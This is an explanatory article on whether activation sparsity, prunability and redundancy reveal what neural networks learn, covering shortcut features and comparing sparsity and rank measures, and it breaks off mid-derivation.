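# Activation sparsity, pruning and compressibility as signs of what a neural network has learned

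## What a trained network learns, and why compression might show it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cow", through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Programmers choose the layout of the steps, and a training procedure sets the constants used in them by repeated correction on many examples. A finished network can have billions of these constants. Engineers often delete a large share of them, or replace the network's internal activity with a much shorter summary, and lose little accuracy. They mostly do this to save memory and electricity. But if a network still works after half of it is deleted, the remaining half should carry some information about what the network learned.

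### Neurons, weights and training

A network consists of neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a constant called a weight, adds up the products together with one more constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero. For inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ and an added constant $b$, the neuron computes

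$$\max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b).$$

The result is the neuron's activation. Because ReLU produces exact zeros, many neurons may have an activation of zero for any one photograph. Activation sparsity is the share of a layer's activations that are zero, or close enough to zero to drop, for a given input.

A network's neurons are grouped into layers, which work in sequence. The first layer receives the pixel values, each later layer receives the activations of the layer before it, and the last produces a score for every possible answer. A layer's representation of an input is the list of activations it produces for that input. A layer of 500 neurons produces 500 numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with 500 axes.

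Training starts from small random weights. The procedure, called gradient descent, runs some labelled examples through the network and computes the loss, a single number for how far the outputs fall from the labels. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this step many thousands of times, usually on a small random batch of examples each time. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Too high a rate can keep training from settling and too low a rate makes it slow, as *Deep Learning for Epidemiologists* (2022) explains for non-specialists. The rate also influences which of the many workable sets of weights training ends on.

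A large network can often get every training example right, if necessary by memorising them, so accuracy on the training data is weak evidence of what it has learned. Researchers therefore hold back some examples as test data and count how many the network labels correctly. They usually get both sets by shuffling and splitting one collection, so the test data have the same incidental patterns as the training data.

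Pruning means setting weights, or whole neurons, of a trained network to zero. Prunability is how much of its accuracy the network keeps after a given share of its weights or neurons is pruned. Compressibility is a broader term for how well fewer numbers or bits can approximate a network or a representation.

### Cows on grass and camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures are from green pastures and most of the camel pictures are from deserts. The network fits its training data but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it learned to tell green landscapes from beige ones.

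Something close to this happens in practice. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image-recognition service pictures of cows. It recognised cows in an alpine pasture but missed or poorly classified those on a beach. They then measured the effect with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Their classifier mislabelled 19% of the animal pictures from camera sites it had seen in training and 41% of those from new sites in the same region, with the same species.

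A feature is a property of the input that a network computes and can use for its output, such as the shape of the animal or the colour of the background. The word can also mean the thing inside the network that represents the property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls these the "content" and "vehicle" senses. Many researchers now think of the vehicle as a direction in the space of activations, since one property is often spread over several neurons.

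Shape is the core feature here because it predicts the label both in training and in the test conditions of interest. Background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label only in training. A spurious feature that is easy to learn is also called a shortcut. A training picture of a cow on sand is a bias-conflicting example, meaning that the spurious feature points to the wrong label.

Suppose 95 of every 100 training pictures show the animal in its usual setting. A network that uses only the background scores 95% on the training data and about 95% on a shuffled test set, so neither score would reveal that it ignores the animal. It scores 50% on an unbiased test set, where each animal stands on grass half the time, and zero on bias-conflicting examples alone.

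In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found three definitions of a shortcut in use: a feature that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that breaks easily when the input is deliberately altered. They argue that in all three, the feature is easy to learn and misleading.

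### What makes a feature simple

Most people would agree that "green" is a simpler feature than "cow-shaped", but it is hard to say why. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, note that the literature has no canonical definition of easy and difficult features. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, object that different works use "drastically different notions" of easiness. Four working definitions are in common use.

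The tidiest example uses parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd or even number of ones. The string 1011 has three ones, so its parity is odd. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so a network that uses all but one of the bits does no better than chance. A parity over more bits therefore counts as more complex. Barsbey and colleagues use an existing dataset in which each input contains a short string whose parity is the spurious feature and a longer string whose parity is the core feature.

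Another version, used by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, counts the straight pieces that a boundary between the classes needs to separate the labels as well as possible using that feature alone. One piece is enough if all the cows lie on one side of a line and all the camels on the other, but it takes four if cows and camels alternate in five bands. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, use a closely related measure, the size of the smallest network that can extract the feature.

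The most practical criterion is ease of learning, meaning how much time or data gradient descent needs before the network computes the feature. It depends on how the feature appears in the input as well as on the rule behind it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) introduces the term "availability" for this, and reports that changing the extent, colour and fineness of detail of an image's background affects how readily networks use it as a shortcut.

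Description length is the number of bits needed to write down a rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives a crude measure of it for networks by multiplying the number of weights by the bits stored for each. This measure is the closest to pruning, since a network with fewer weights takes fewer bits to store.

A function can be simple in one of these four senses but not in another. The parity of twenty given bits can be described in one line, but it is very hard to learn by gradient descent. Qiu and colleagues compare parities with "staircase" functions, sums such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ in which each term builds on the one before. The time to learn a parity grows exponentially with the number of bits, while the time to learn a staircase grows only polynomially. So the claim that a compressible network has learned something simple may be true in one sense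 and false in another, and it helps to check which sense an experiment used.

### Three expectations about compressible networks

Suppose that someone prunes 80% of the cow-and-camel network and its accuracy on an ordinary test set hardly moves. Is that good news?

High prunability may well be a bad sign. A few neurons that average colour over the picture could probably tell green from beige, but recognising a cow from any angle takes detectors for edges, legs, horns and their arrangement. A network that survives heavy pruning may have learned a shortcut such as colour instead of building those detectors.

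The opposite expectation is that a highly compressible network has found a general rule, because a rule covers all the training pictures at once, while a network that memorised them must store something about each one. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied a related question using a toy problem with 128 possible inputs, each a string of seven bits. When 64 of the inputs are used for training, about $2 \times 10^{19}$ different functions fit that half perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the other half. Networks do much better when the true rule has a short description, because they strongly favour functions with short descriptions. When Mingard and colleagues weakened that preference by starting certain networks from much larger random weights, accuracy on the simpler rules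 fell significantly. However, they measured the complexity of the function, not the share of weights that could be pruned, and a network that computes a simpler function can't necessarily be pruned more.

These expectations sound contradictory, but the comparison is different in each. The first sets a shortcut against the core rule, and the second sets a rule against a pile of memorised cases. Both could hold at once, with the shortcut cheapest, the core rule dearer and memorisation dearest of all. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put this into a formula. An ideal learner with $N$ training examples picks the predictor $p$ that minimises

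$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor and $D(p)$ is the average number of bits per example wasted because its predictions are imperfect. Say the background rule takes 100 bits and wastes 0.2 bits per picture, and the shape rule takes 1,100 bits and wastes nothing. (The numbers are only for illustration.) The background rule is then the better bargain up to 5,000 pictures, and the shape rule after that.

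However, more data does not always help. If the pictures also contain intricate cues that predict the label only in the training conditions, then with a large enough $N$ the gain in prediction will outweigh the added complexity of learning those cues too. Marty and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits that carried a misleading colour and a bank of arbitrary watermarks, which a network can exploit only by memorising them. The features their networks used changed with the amount of data as the theory predicts. If this is right, both very compressible and very incompressible networks are suspect, and a single compressibility score does not show where the good range lies.

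A third possibility is that compressibility comes from the training process and has little to do with features. Adding a penalty on nonzero weights to the loss will probably produce a sparser network, whether it relies on the grass or the cow. A network can also implement a short rule with more weights than it needs, so that pruning removes the excess and leaves the rule unchanged. Barsbey and colleagues found that raising the learning rate made networks both easier to prune and less dependent on spurious features. The learning rate could therefore make the two properties correlate even if neither is itself a sign of the other.

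### Containing a feature and relying on it

Saying that a network "has learned" a feature can mean two things. It can mean that the network contains the feature, so an observer could work out its value from the activations, or that the network relies on the feature, so changing it would change the output. One is true without the other more often than one might expect.

The main evidence comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). The paper uses Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, and trains a network on a version in which bird and background always match. On test pictures that mixed the two freely, the network's accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background was 38.4%. When the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, the same network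 reached 94% without further training, compared with 95.5% for a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. So the first network could recognise the birds nearly as well as one trained without natural backgrounds, but when bird and background conflicted, its predictions often followed the background.

That network had already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, so it may have already learned features of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the two halves always indicated the same class in training, accuracy on the worst combination of halves was 0%. The researchers then refitted only the last layer on balanced examples, which recovered the harder feature with high accuracy when the task was to tell a 7 from a 9 or a coat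 from a dress. This failed for cars and trucks, the hardest pair, unless the original training had included a few examples in which the halves indicated different classes.

Refitting a last layer in this way is a form of probing, which means training a small classifier to read a property off the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network learned it in training. Hermann and Lampinen could read the colour of an object perfectly from one of the upper layers of untrained networks. In some settings they also found the reverse of Kirichenko's result. Training on an easy feature left a harder one less readable than it had been in the random network, so a core feature does not always survive next to a shortcut.

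A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, or miss information that it does. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts objects in an image. They copied activations from one image's run into another's to see whether the answer changed. In the final layers, a probe on the image patches that held objects gave the count with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping those activations had no effect on the output. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but the swap flipped the answer. Testing reliance therefore requires an intervention. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. Shah and colleagues intervene on the input, shuffling one feature across examples so that it no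 longer predicts the label. If accuracy drops to chance, the network was relying on that feature.

Pruning is also an intervention, though a blunt one, and its measured effect on accuracy depends on the test data. Weights that detect a core feature the network has learned but doesn't use add little to accuracy on ordinary test data. Pruning that keeps only the weights needed for that accuracy may therefore remove the cow detectors and keep the grass detectors.

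A related risk is that a summary of a network's activations can hide some of what it has learned. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to report two properties of a 32-bit string through separate outputs: the value of one bit, and the parity of four others. The network reached perfect test accuracy on both, but in the last layer before the outputs, the single bit accounted for far more of the variation in activations than the parity did. The two directions with the most variation separated the inputs by that bit alone. Someone who compressed the layer to those two directions would therefore think the network computes only the easy feature, the single bit.

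## How sparsity, prunability and redundancy are measured

The experiment by Lampinen and colleagues showed that a summary of a layer can leave out a feature the network computes. What a summary leaves out depends on the formula used to compute it, and researchers use the same few names for many different formulas. A network can look highly compressible by one formula and hardly compressible by another.

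### Counting zeros

The simplest measure is activation sparsity itself. If a layer has $d$ neurons and produces the activations $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, then

$$\text{Sparsity}(z) = 1 - \frac{\|z\|_0}{d},$$

where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of activations that are not zero. A layer of four neurons that produces $(3, 0, 0, 0)$ has a sparsity of 0.75.

One can also pick a single neuron and count the inputs on which it stays silent. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, calls this lifetime sparsity. For neuron $u$ and $N$ inputs it is

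$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|H_{iu}| \le \varepsilon\,\big],$$

where $H_{iu}$ is the neuron's activation on input $i$, $\varepsilon$ is a small cutoff, and the bracket counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The average over neurons equals the average sparsity over inputs at the same cutoff, because both count the zeros in one table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron.

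Layers that behave very differently can have the same average fraction of zeros. Suppose each of four neurons in one layer fires on a different one of four inputs, so the neuron that fired identifies the input. In another layer, one neuron fires on all four inputs, at different strengths, and the other three never fire, so the layer effectively has only one neuron. In both layers, 75% of the activations are zero.

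Trained networks with similar average sparsity can also have very different numbers of dead neurons, which are silent on every input. Leon trained variants of a network with 1,000 hidden neurons to compute the parity of three bits among forty. In one variant, the average neuron was silent on 86% of inputs and 83% of the neurons were dead. In another, the average neuron was silent on 83% of inputs but only 14% were dead. So the live neurons fired on roughly 80% of inputs in the first variant and 20% in the second. Anyone who treats sparsity as a sign of specialised neurons should therefore check for dead neurons first.

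The measured sparsity also depends on the cutoff. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, point out that a count of exact zeros treats a tiny value like a large one, so a little noise ruins it, and that a count with a cutoff means little unless the cutoff is well chosen. For example, the activations $(3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ have a sparsity of 0 with no cutoff and 0.75 with a cutoff of 0.2. There is no standard cutoff, and Leon used $10^{-4}$ for one task and $10^{-7}$ for another. Barsbey and colleagues note that counting exact zeros is also useless for activation functions that never output zero.

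### Measuring concentration

Hoyer sparsity avoids the cutoff by asking how unevenly the activity is spread over the neurons:

$$\text{Hoyer}(z) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|z\|_1 / \|z\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}.$$

Here $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the activations, and $\|z\|_2$ is the vector's length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. For $(3, 0, 0, 0)$ both are 3, so the ratio is 1 and the Hoyer value is $(2-1)/(2-1) = 1$, the maximum. For $(1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5)$ the sum is 6 and the length is 3, so the Hoyer value is 0. The noisy vector $(3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ has a Hoyer value of about 0.90, which seems about right.

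In both of Leon's variants, the average Hoyer value per input was at least 0.99. This means that on a typical input, one or two neurons accounted for nearly all the activity, and most of the hundred or so neurons counted as active were barely above the cutoff.

Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen sparsity measures against six criteria, four of which come from the economics of inequality. Taking from a large activation and giving to a small one should lower sparsity. Multiplying everything by a constant should leave it unchanged, and adding a constant to everything should lower it. Making a copy of the whole list should change nothing. Making one activation enormous should raise sparsity, and so should adding a zero. Only the Gini index, the usual measure of income inequality, meets all six. With the activations sorted from smallest to largest, so that $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest in size,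 it is

$$\text{Gini}(z) = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{z_{(k)}}{\|z\|_1}\cdot\frac{d - k + \tfrac12}{d}.$$

Hoyer sparsity fails only the criterion that duplicating a layer's neurons should not change its sparsity. When the four-neuron layer $(3,0,0,0)$ is duplicated to give $(3,0,0,0,3,0,0,0)$, the Hoyer value drops from 1 to 0.77, while the Gini index stays at 0.75. Hurley and Rickard admit that this criterion is somewhat controversial, but it matters when comparing a narrow network with a wide one, because a difference in Hoyer values may come partly from the number of neurons.

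Two other measures ask how much of the activity a few neurons carry. Top-$k$ energy, which Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, apply to language models, adds up the squares of the largest $k\%$ of the activations and divides by the sum of all the squares:

$$S_{\text{Top-}k}(z) = \frac{\sum_{i \in T_k} z_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2},$$

where $T_k$ is the set of those largest activations. With $k = 25$, the vector $(3,0,0,0)$ scores 1 and the flat vector scores 0.25, the lowest possible value. Squaring gives large activations most of the weight, which is useful in language models, whose internal activations are rarely exactly zero. In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, Jin and colleagues found that 5% of the coordinates in the last layer carried between 57% and 76% of the energy on average, depending on the kind of prompt. A count of exact zeros would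 probably have shown almost nothing there.

Barsbey and colleagues use $(q,\kappa)$-compressibility, which measures how well one can approximate the vector after keeping only a share $\kappa$ of its entries:

$$(q,\kappa)\text{-Compressibility}(z) = 1 - \frac{\min_{y} \|z - y\|_q}{\|z\|_q}.$$

The minimum runs over all vectors $y$ with at most $\lceil \kappa d \rceil$ nonzero entries, and the best choice keeps the entries of $z$ that are largest in magnitude. For $q = 2$, the compressibility is $1 - \sqrt{1 - E}$, where $E$ is the top-$k$ energy, the share of the energy in the kept entries. The two measures therefore rank vectors identically when they keep the same number of entries, but their values can be far apart. An energy of 0.90 corresponds to a compressibility of only 0.68, so comparing numbers across papers requires checking which formula produced them.

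### Axes and directions

All the measures so far depend on how the activity lines up with individual neurons, so rotating the activation space can change their values. For example, the vectors $(3,0,0,0)$ and $(1.5,1.5,1.5,1.5)$ have the same length, so a rotation of the four-dimensional activation space can turn one into the other. The first has a share of zeros of 0.75 and a Hoyer value of 1, while both values are 0 for the second.

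A layer's activation sparsity can change without changing what the network computes, because the next layer only takes weighted sums of the activations. If the activations are rotated in the same way for every input, and the next layer's weights are rotated to match, every weighted sum stays the same, so the rest of the network computes exactly what it did before. The features also stay the same, if a feature is a direction in activation space.

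Sparsity can still be meaningful in a ReLU layer, because the axes defined by its neurons are special. ReLU acts on one neuron at a time and never outputs a negative number, so the layer could not produce most of these rotated activations. But low sparsity is weak evidence that a layer computes many features, because a single feature spread over all four neurons looks just as dense.

Rank measures count directions instead of neurons. They start from the activations for a whole dataset, subtract each neuron's average, and find the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. This is called principal component analysis. If the variances along these directions are $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, the participation ratio is

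$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

It equals $m$ when the variation is spread evenly over $m$ directions and falls towards 1 as a single direction takes over. Effective rank uses the same idea with an entropy. Leon takes the singular values $s_k$ of the centred table of activations, which are proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$, turns them into shares $p_k = s_k / \sum_j s_j$, and computes

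$$R_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)}{\min(N, n)}$$

for $N$ inputs and $n$ neurons. The numerator is again an effective number of directions. Dividing by $\min(N,n)$ turns it into a share of the possible maximum.

Rotating the whole dataset changes the directions but not the variances along them, so neither measure changes. The measures also distinguish between the two layers that were both 75% zeros. The selective layer has a participation ratio of 3, because subtracting the averages removes one of its four directions, while the layer with three dead neurons has a participation ratio of 1.

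A feature that accounts for little of the variation adds little to a rank measure, even if the output depends on it. With variances of 9 and 1, the participation ratio is 1.22 and the numerator of Leon's formula is 1.75, although two directions are in use. The parity feature that Lampinen and colleagues trained would likewise add almost nothing to the score. The scale of individual neurons also matters. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and added constant by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10, leaves the network's output unchanged but multiplies that neuron's variance by 100. This rescaling changes the participation ratio and the Hoyer value, but not the number of exact zeros.

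Jin and colleagues use the name "effective rank" for a quantity they compute from the coordinates of a single activation vector, using the shares $p_i = z_i^2/\sum_j z_j^2$. It equals 0.25 for $(3,0,0,0)$ and 1 for $(1.5,1.5,1.5,1.5)$. Despite its name, it is another measure of concentration over neurons, and it changes under rotation.

Counting neurons and counting directions can lead to opposite conclusions about which network is more compressed. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) studied networks that learn to play Atari games by trial and error. Some kept their image-processing layers at their random starting weights, and others trained every layer. On Breakout, the partly frozen networks used 17 to 25 of 64 neurons, with a participation ratio of about 10 to 14. A fully trained network used 51 neurons, with a participation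 ratio of about 3.6. The partly frozen networks were therefore more compressed by neuron count but less compressed by participation ratio. The comparison is imperfect because Norton counted neurons in one layer and took the participation ratio from the next, and the 3.6 comes from a single network.

That same network had a participation ratio of 8.9 when the game carried out every action and 3.6 when the game sometimes repeated the previous action instead, though its weights were identical in both tests. A rank measure therefore depends on the inputs as well as the network, and changing the inputs can more than double it.

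### Pruning and accuracy

None of these measures shows whether the network uses the activity they describe. Norton found an example in the game Freeway, where an agent can earn about 65% of the best possible reward by moving up on every frame, without looking at the screen. Several networks had only one to five active neurons. Setting those neurons to zero reduced the reward to zero in two of these networks but had no effect in others, which suggests that the active neurons in the latter were leftovers rather than a compact solution to the game.

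Barsbey and colleagues run the same kind of test with accuracy in place of reward. They define the $\kappa$-prunability of a network $f$ as

$$\kappa P(f) = \frac{\text{Acc}\left(f^{(\kappa)}\right)}{\text{Acc}(f)},$$

where $f^{(\kappa)}$ is the network after someone has set a share $\kappa$ of its parameters to zero, and Acc is accuracy on an unbiased test set. Confusingly, $\kappa$ is the share removed here, whereas in $(q,\kappa)$-compressibility it is the share kept. Barsbey and colleagues remove whole neurons, or whole filters (the equivalent in image-processing layers), and sum the ratio over the levels 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. Under that formula, a network that lost nothing would score 9. The values they report run from 0.195 to 0.999, so they appear to be averages over the nine levels.

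The ratio can mislead when networks differ in accuracy because it includes accuracy that comes from guessing, which is 10% with ten equally common classes. A network that falls from 90% to 45% scores 0.5 and is still well above chance. A network that falls from 20% to 10% also scores 0.5, but it now does no better than guessing. At 10% accuracy, the first network would score only 0.11. Subtracting the 10% from both accuracies before dividing would fix this, giving 0.44 for the first network and 0 for the second. In Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, including chance accuracy helps the less accurate networks, but they still tended to score lower, so it can't explain the main result.

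The extreme case is a network that relies entirely on a shortcut, such as the cow-and-camel network that uses only the background. It scores 50% on an unbiased test set, and still scores 50% after being pruned until it always predicts "cow". Its $\kappa$-prunability is therefore 1, because pruning did not lower its accuracy. On an ordinary test set, where it scored 95% before pruning, the same pruning would give a $\kappa$-prunability of 0.53. A high score is therefore informative only alongside the accuracy before pruning.

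### Prunable units and redundant units

A neural network might do without some of its neurons either because the rest of the network doesn't use their activity or because other neurons already supply the same activity. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, preprint 2019, AAAI 2021) distinguishes these two cases. It defines a set of neurons as prunable if removing it leaves the network's output roughly unchanged across the data. A neuron is redundant if its activity is a linear combination of the activity of others in the same layer.

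Deleting a redundant neuron without changing the network's output usually requires adjusting the weights of other neurons. Suppose neuron 3's activation always equals neuron 1's plus twice neuron 2's, and neuron 3 has an outgoing weight $w$. If we delete neuron 3, then add $w$ to neuron 1's outgoing weight and $2w$ to neuron 2's, the next layer receives exactly the same sum. If we set neuron 3 to zero without adjusting the other weights, the output may change a great deal.

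Casper and colleagues prove that either property can appear without the other by building three networks. They start each one from a narrow network whose last hidden layer has activations $u$ and outgoing weights $\theta$, so its output is the weighted sum $\theta^{\top}u$. They then double the layer's width without changing the output.

To get neurons that are both prunable and redundant, they copy the layer's neurons, so that its activations are $[u, u]$, and set the copies' outgoing weights to zero. The copies are redundant because they duplicate the original activations, and prunable because their zero outgoing weights prevent them from affecting the output.

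To get prunable neurons without more redundancy, they add neurons whose activations $v$ are unrelated to $u$ and to each other across the data, again with outgoing weights of zero. No combination of the other neurons could reproduce $v$, but removing the added neurons wouldn't change the network's output.

To get redundancy without prunability, Casper and colleagues copy the layer again but give the two halves outgoing weights of $\tfrac12(\theta + b)$ and $\tfrac12(\theta - b)$, where $b$ is very large. With $\theta = 1$, $b = 100$ and an activation of 2, one copy contributes 101 and the other −99, so the sum is still 2. Removing either copy changes the output to −99 or 101. They repeat each construction backwards through the earlier layers, which doubles the whole network.

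The first and last of these networks have identical activations in the doubled layer. No measure of those activations, whether it counts zeros, concentration or rank, could tell them apart, yet one can lose half of its neurons without harm and the other can hardly lose any. So activation sparsity and rank cannot settle how prunable a network is. (The construction with large opposing weights shows only what is possible. Training with a penalty on large weights would discourage it.)

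Another example in the paper concerns shortcuts. Suppose each input has one bit followed by a string of $N$ bits, and the first bit always equals the parity of the string. A network can label such data by copying the first bit, which takes one neuron, or by working out the parity, which it can do with $2^N$ neurons that each recognise one string. Two networks of equal width could then give the same answers on all the data, but the one that copies the first bit would be far more prunable, because it needs only one of its neurons while the other needs all of them. This example is hand-built, though, and doesn't show that trained networks behave the same way.

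Casper and colleagues used practical versions of both definitions for trained networks. Finding the largest removable set of neurons is computationally infeasible, so they removed random sets of increasing size and estimated what share could be removed before 20% of the network's answers on the test set changed. They tracked changes in answers rather than accuracy because two networks can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. To measure redundancy, they used principal component analysis to find how many directions cover 95% of the variation in a layer, and counted the neurons beyond that number as redundant.

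They then varied the width of several image classifiers from a quarter of the usual size to four times it. Test accuracy did not fall as the networks grew. They tracked the gain $g$, the factor by which the number of prunable or redundant neurons grows when the width doubles. In an untrained network both gains should be 2 on average, so that the shares of prunable and redundant neurons stay constant. In trained networks both gains were above 2 in nearly every setting, which means that wider networks had a larger share of dispensable neurons. The exceptions were redundancy in Inception-v3 and prunability in ResNet56 when it was trained on random labels. The number of neurons that were not dispensable also rose with width, but more slowly.

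Casper and colleagues trained otherwise identical networks from three common random initialisations and found that networks with more prunable neurons had fewer redundant ones. The balance between the two depended on how widely the starting weights were spread, while the shape of their distribution made little difference. A researcher who measured only prunability would have concluded that some of these networks were using their extra width, when much of it consisted of neurons that nearly duplicated others.

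The test with random labels is the most important for interpretation. The researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so the networks could only memorise them. All networks of the usual size or larger fitted at least 99% of these labels, and wider ones still had a larger share of redundant neurons. A growing share of redundant neurons therefore does not prove that a network has found a rule that generalises.

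It also doesn't require any structure in the inputs. Small networks were trained on 1,000 examples made of independent random numbers, with labels from another network with random weights. The gains were smaller than for images but still above 2. The spread of the starting weights strongly affected redundancy when each input had 10,000 numbers, but hardly affected it when each had 10. Much of what these measures detect therefore seems to come from the network's width and how training begins.

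### What each measure requires

| Measure | What it needs | What the researcher must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Share of zeros | Activations | A cutoff, unless only exact zeros count |
| Hoyer sparsity, Gini index | Activations | Nothing further |
| Top-$k$ energy, $(q,\kappa)$-compressibility | Activations | The share of entries to keep, and $q$ |
| Participation ratio, effective rank | Activations over a dataset | The dataset |
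| Redundant units | Activations over a dataset | How much variation may go unexplained |
| Prunable units | Repeated runs with neurons removed | How many answers may change |
| $\kappa$-prunability | Repeated runs, correct labels and an unbiased test set | The pruning rule and levels |

The measure in the last row, $\kappa$-prunability, requires an unbiased test set, which can only be built by someone who already knows what the spurious feature is. This is possible in an experiment with a planted shortcut, but $\kappa$-prunability can't reveal a shortcut nobody has thought of. The other measures need no labels, so anyone can apply them to an unfamiliar network, but their scores have no built-in connection to whether the network's predictions are correct.

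Findings with one measure also don't carry over to another. Barsbey and colleagues report that some learning rates are high enough to raise prunability but not activation sparsity. Casper and colleagues saw no clear effect of learning rate on either prunable or redundant neurons. Both results can be correct, because Casper and colleagues multiplied the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per training step) by the same factor, and they counted changed answers instead of lost accuracy on an unbiased test set.

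None of the measures in the table involves retraining. Many pruning methods retrain the network after each cut, which lets the remaining weights compensate for the deleted ones. Accuracy after retraining therefore shows how small a network can be and still learn the task. That size may be much smaller than the part of the original network that its answers depended on.

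## What makes activations sparse

A ReLU layer with random weights sets about half of its activations to zero, because a random weighted sum is negative about as often as it is positive. Any further zeros must come from training. If these extra zeros appeared only when the data had structure to learn, activation sparsity would be a useful sign of learning.

### Sparsity without a penalty

Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, looked for the source of these zeros in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Its layers alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. For a token vector $x$, the MLP computes

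$$a = \text{ReLU}(K^{\top}x), \qquad \text{output} = Va,$$

where $K$ holds the incoming weights of the MLP's neurons and $V$ holds their outgoing weights. Li and colleagues counted the nonzero entries of $a$.

The main example is T5-Base, a language model with 24 MLPs of 3,072 neurons each, trained to fill in missing stretches of web text. Although nothing in the loss rewarded zeros, the share of active neurons fell from about 50% at the start of training to an average of 2.7%, or about 83 neurons per MLP for each token. The share was 1.1% in the sparsest layer and 12.0% in the densest. These shares were almost the same on new text as on the training text. A vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify images also became sparse.

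In the first layer of a trained T5-Base, different tokens activated different neurons. About 93.5% of the neurons fired on fewer than one token in ten, but every neuron fired on at least a few of the roughly 410,000 tokens tested, so dead neurons did not cause the sparsity.

Larger models were sparser. In a version of T5 with 32 encoder layers, many middle layers had less than 1% of their neurons active. Widening the MLPs lowered the share of active neurons but raised their number, so wider networks were sparser only if sparsity is measured as a share.

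### Training on noise

Li and colleagues then removed possible causes one at a time. They used a vision transformer and ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million photographs in about 21,000 categories.

Activations can be sparse even without meaningful labels. Researchers tested whether such labels cause sparsity by organising the data in a way that needs few neurons per image. They replaced 50%, 70% or all of the labels with random ones. Activations became sparser as the share of random labels rose to 70%. With entirely random labels, the first five of the twelve layers were sparser than in the normal network and the other seven were denser, but every layer still had fewer than 10% of its neurons active.

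Activations stayed sparse when the researchers replaced every photograph with random pixels. This suggests that the sparsity doesn't depend on the structure of real images, which vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow. The first four layers became sparser and the last few denser, but density again stayed below 10% in every layer.

The remaining possible explanation was spare capacity, since a network large enough to memorise its data may need few neurons to do so. To test this, Li and colleagues generated random images with random labels and never repeated an example. The only thing to learn from such data is that all labels are equally common, and memorising one example does not help with the next. The first four layers were again sparser than normal. The next four were considerably denser, with roughly 10% to 20% of their neurons active, still far below 50%.

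Sparse activations alone don't show that a network has learned any structure in its data. A layer with 5% of its neurons active could belong to a good image classifier or to a network trained on noise.

The data and labels do affect how sparse the activations are, so sparsity may be of some use for comparing networks of the same design. But the direction of the change is hard to interpret. Partly random labels made the network sparser although they contain less structure, and fully random data had opposite effects on early and middle layers, which an average over all layers could hide.

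### Why the first steps push activations down

If neither the data nor the labels are necessary, the training process itself is the likely cause. Li and colleagues proved a theorem about its first step. Consider the last ReLU layer before the output. Let $p_j$ be the sum that neuron $j$ passes into its ReLU, and let $v_j$ be the vector of its outgoing weights. The network's output is

$$f = \sum_j \max(0, p_j)\, v_j .$$

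Take the loss $\tfrac12\|f-y\|^2$, where $y$ is the label written as a vector. For a neuron $i$ that is active, the effect of slightly raising $p_i$ is

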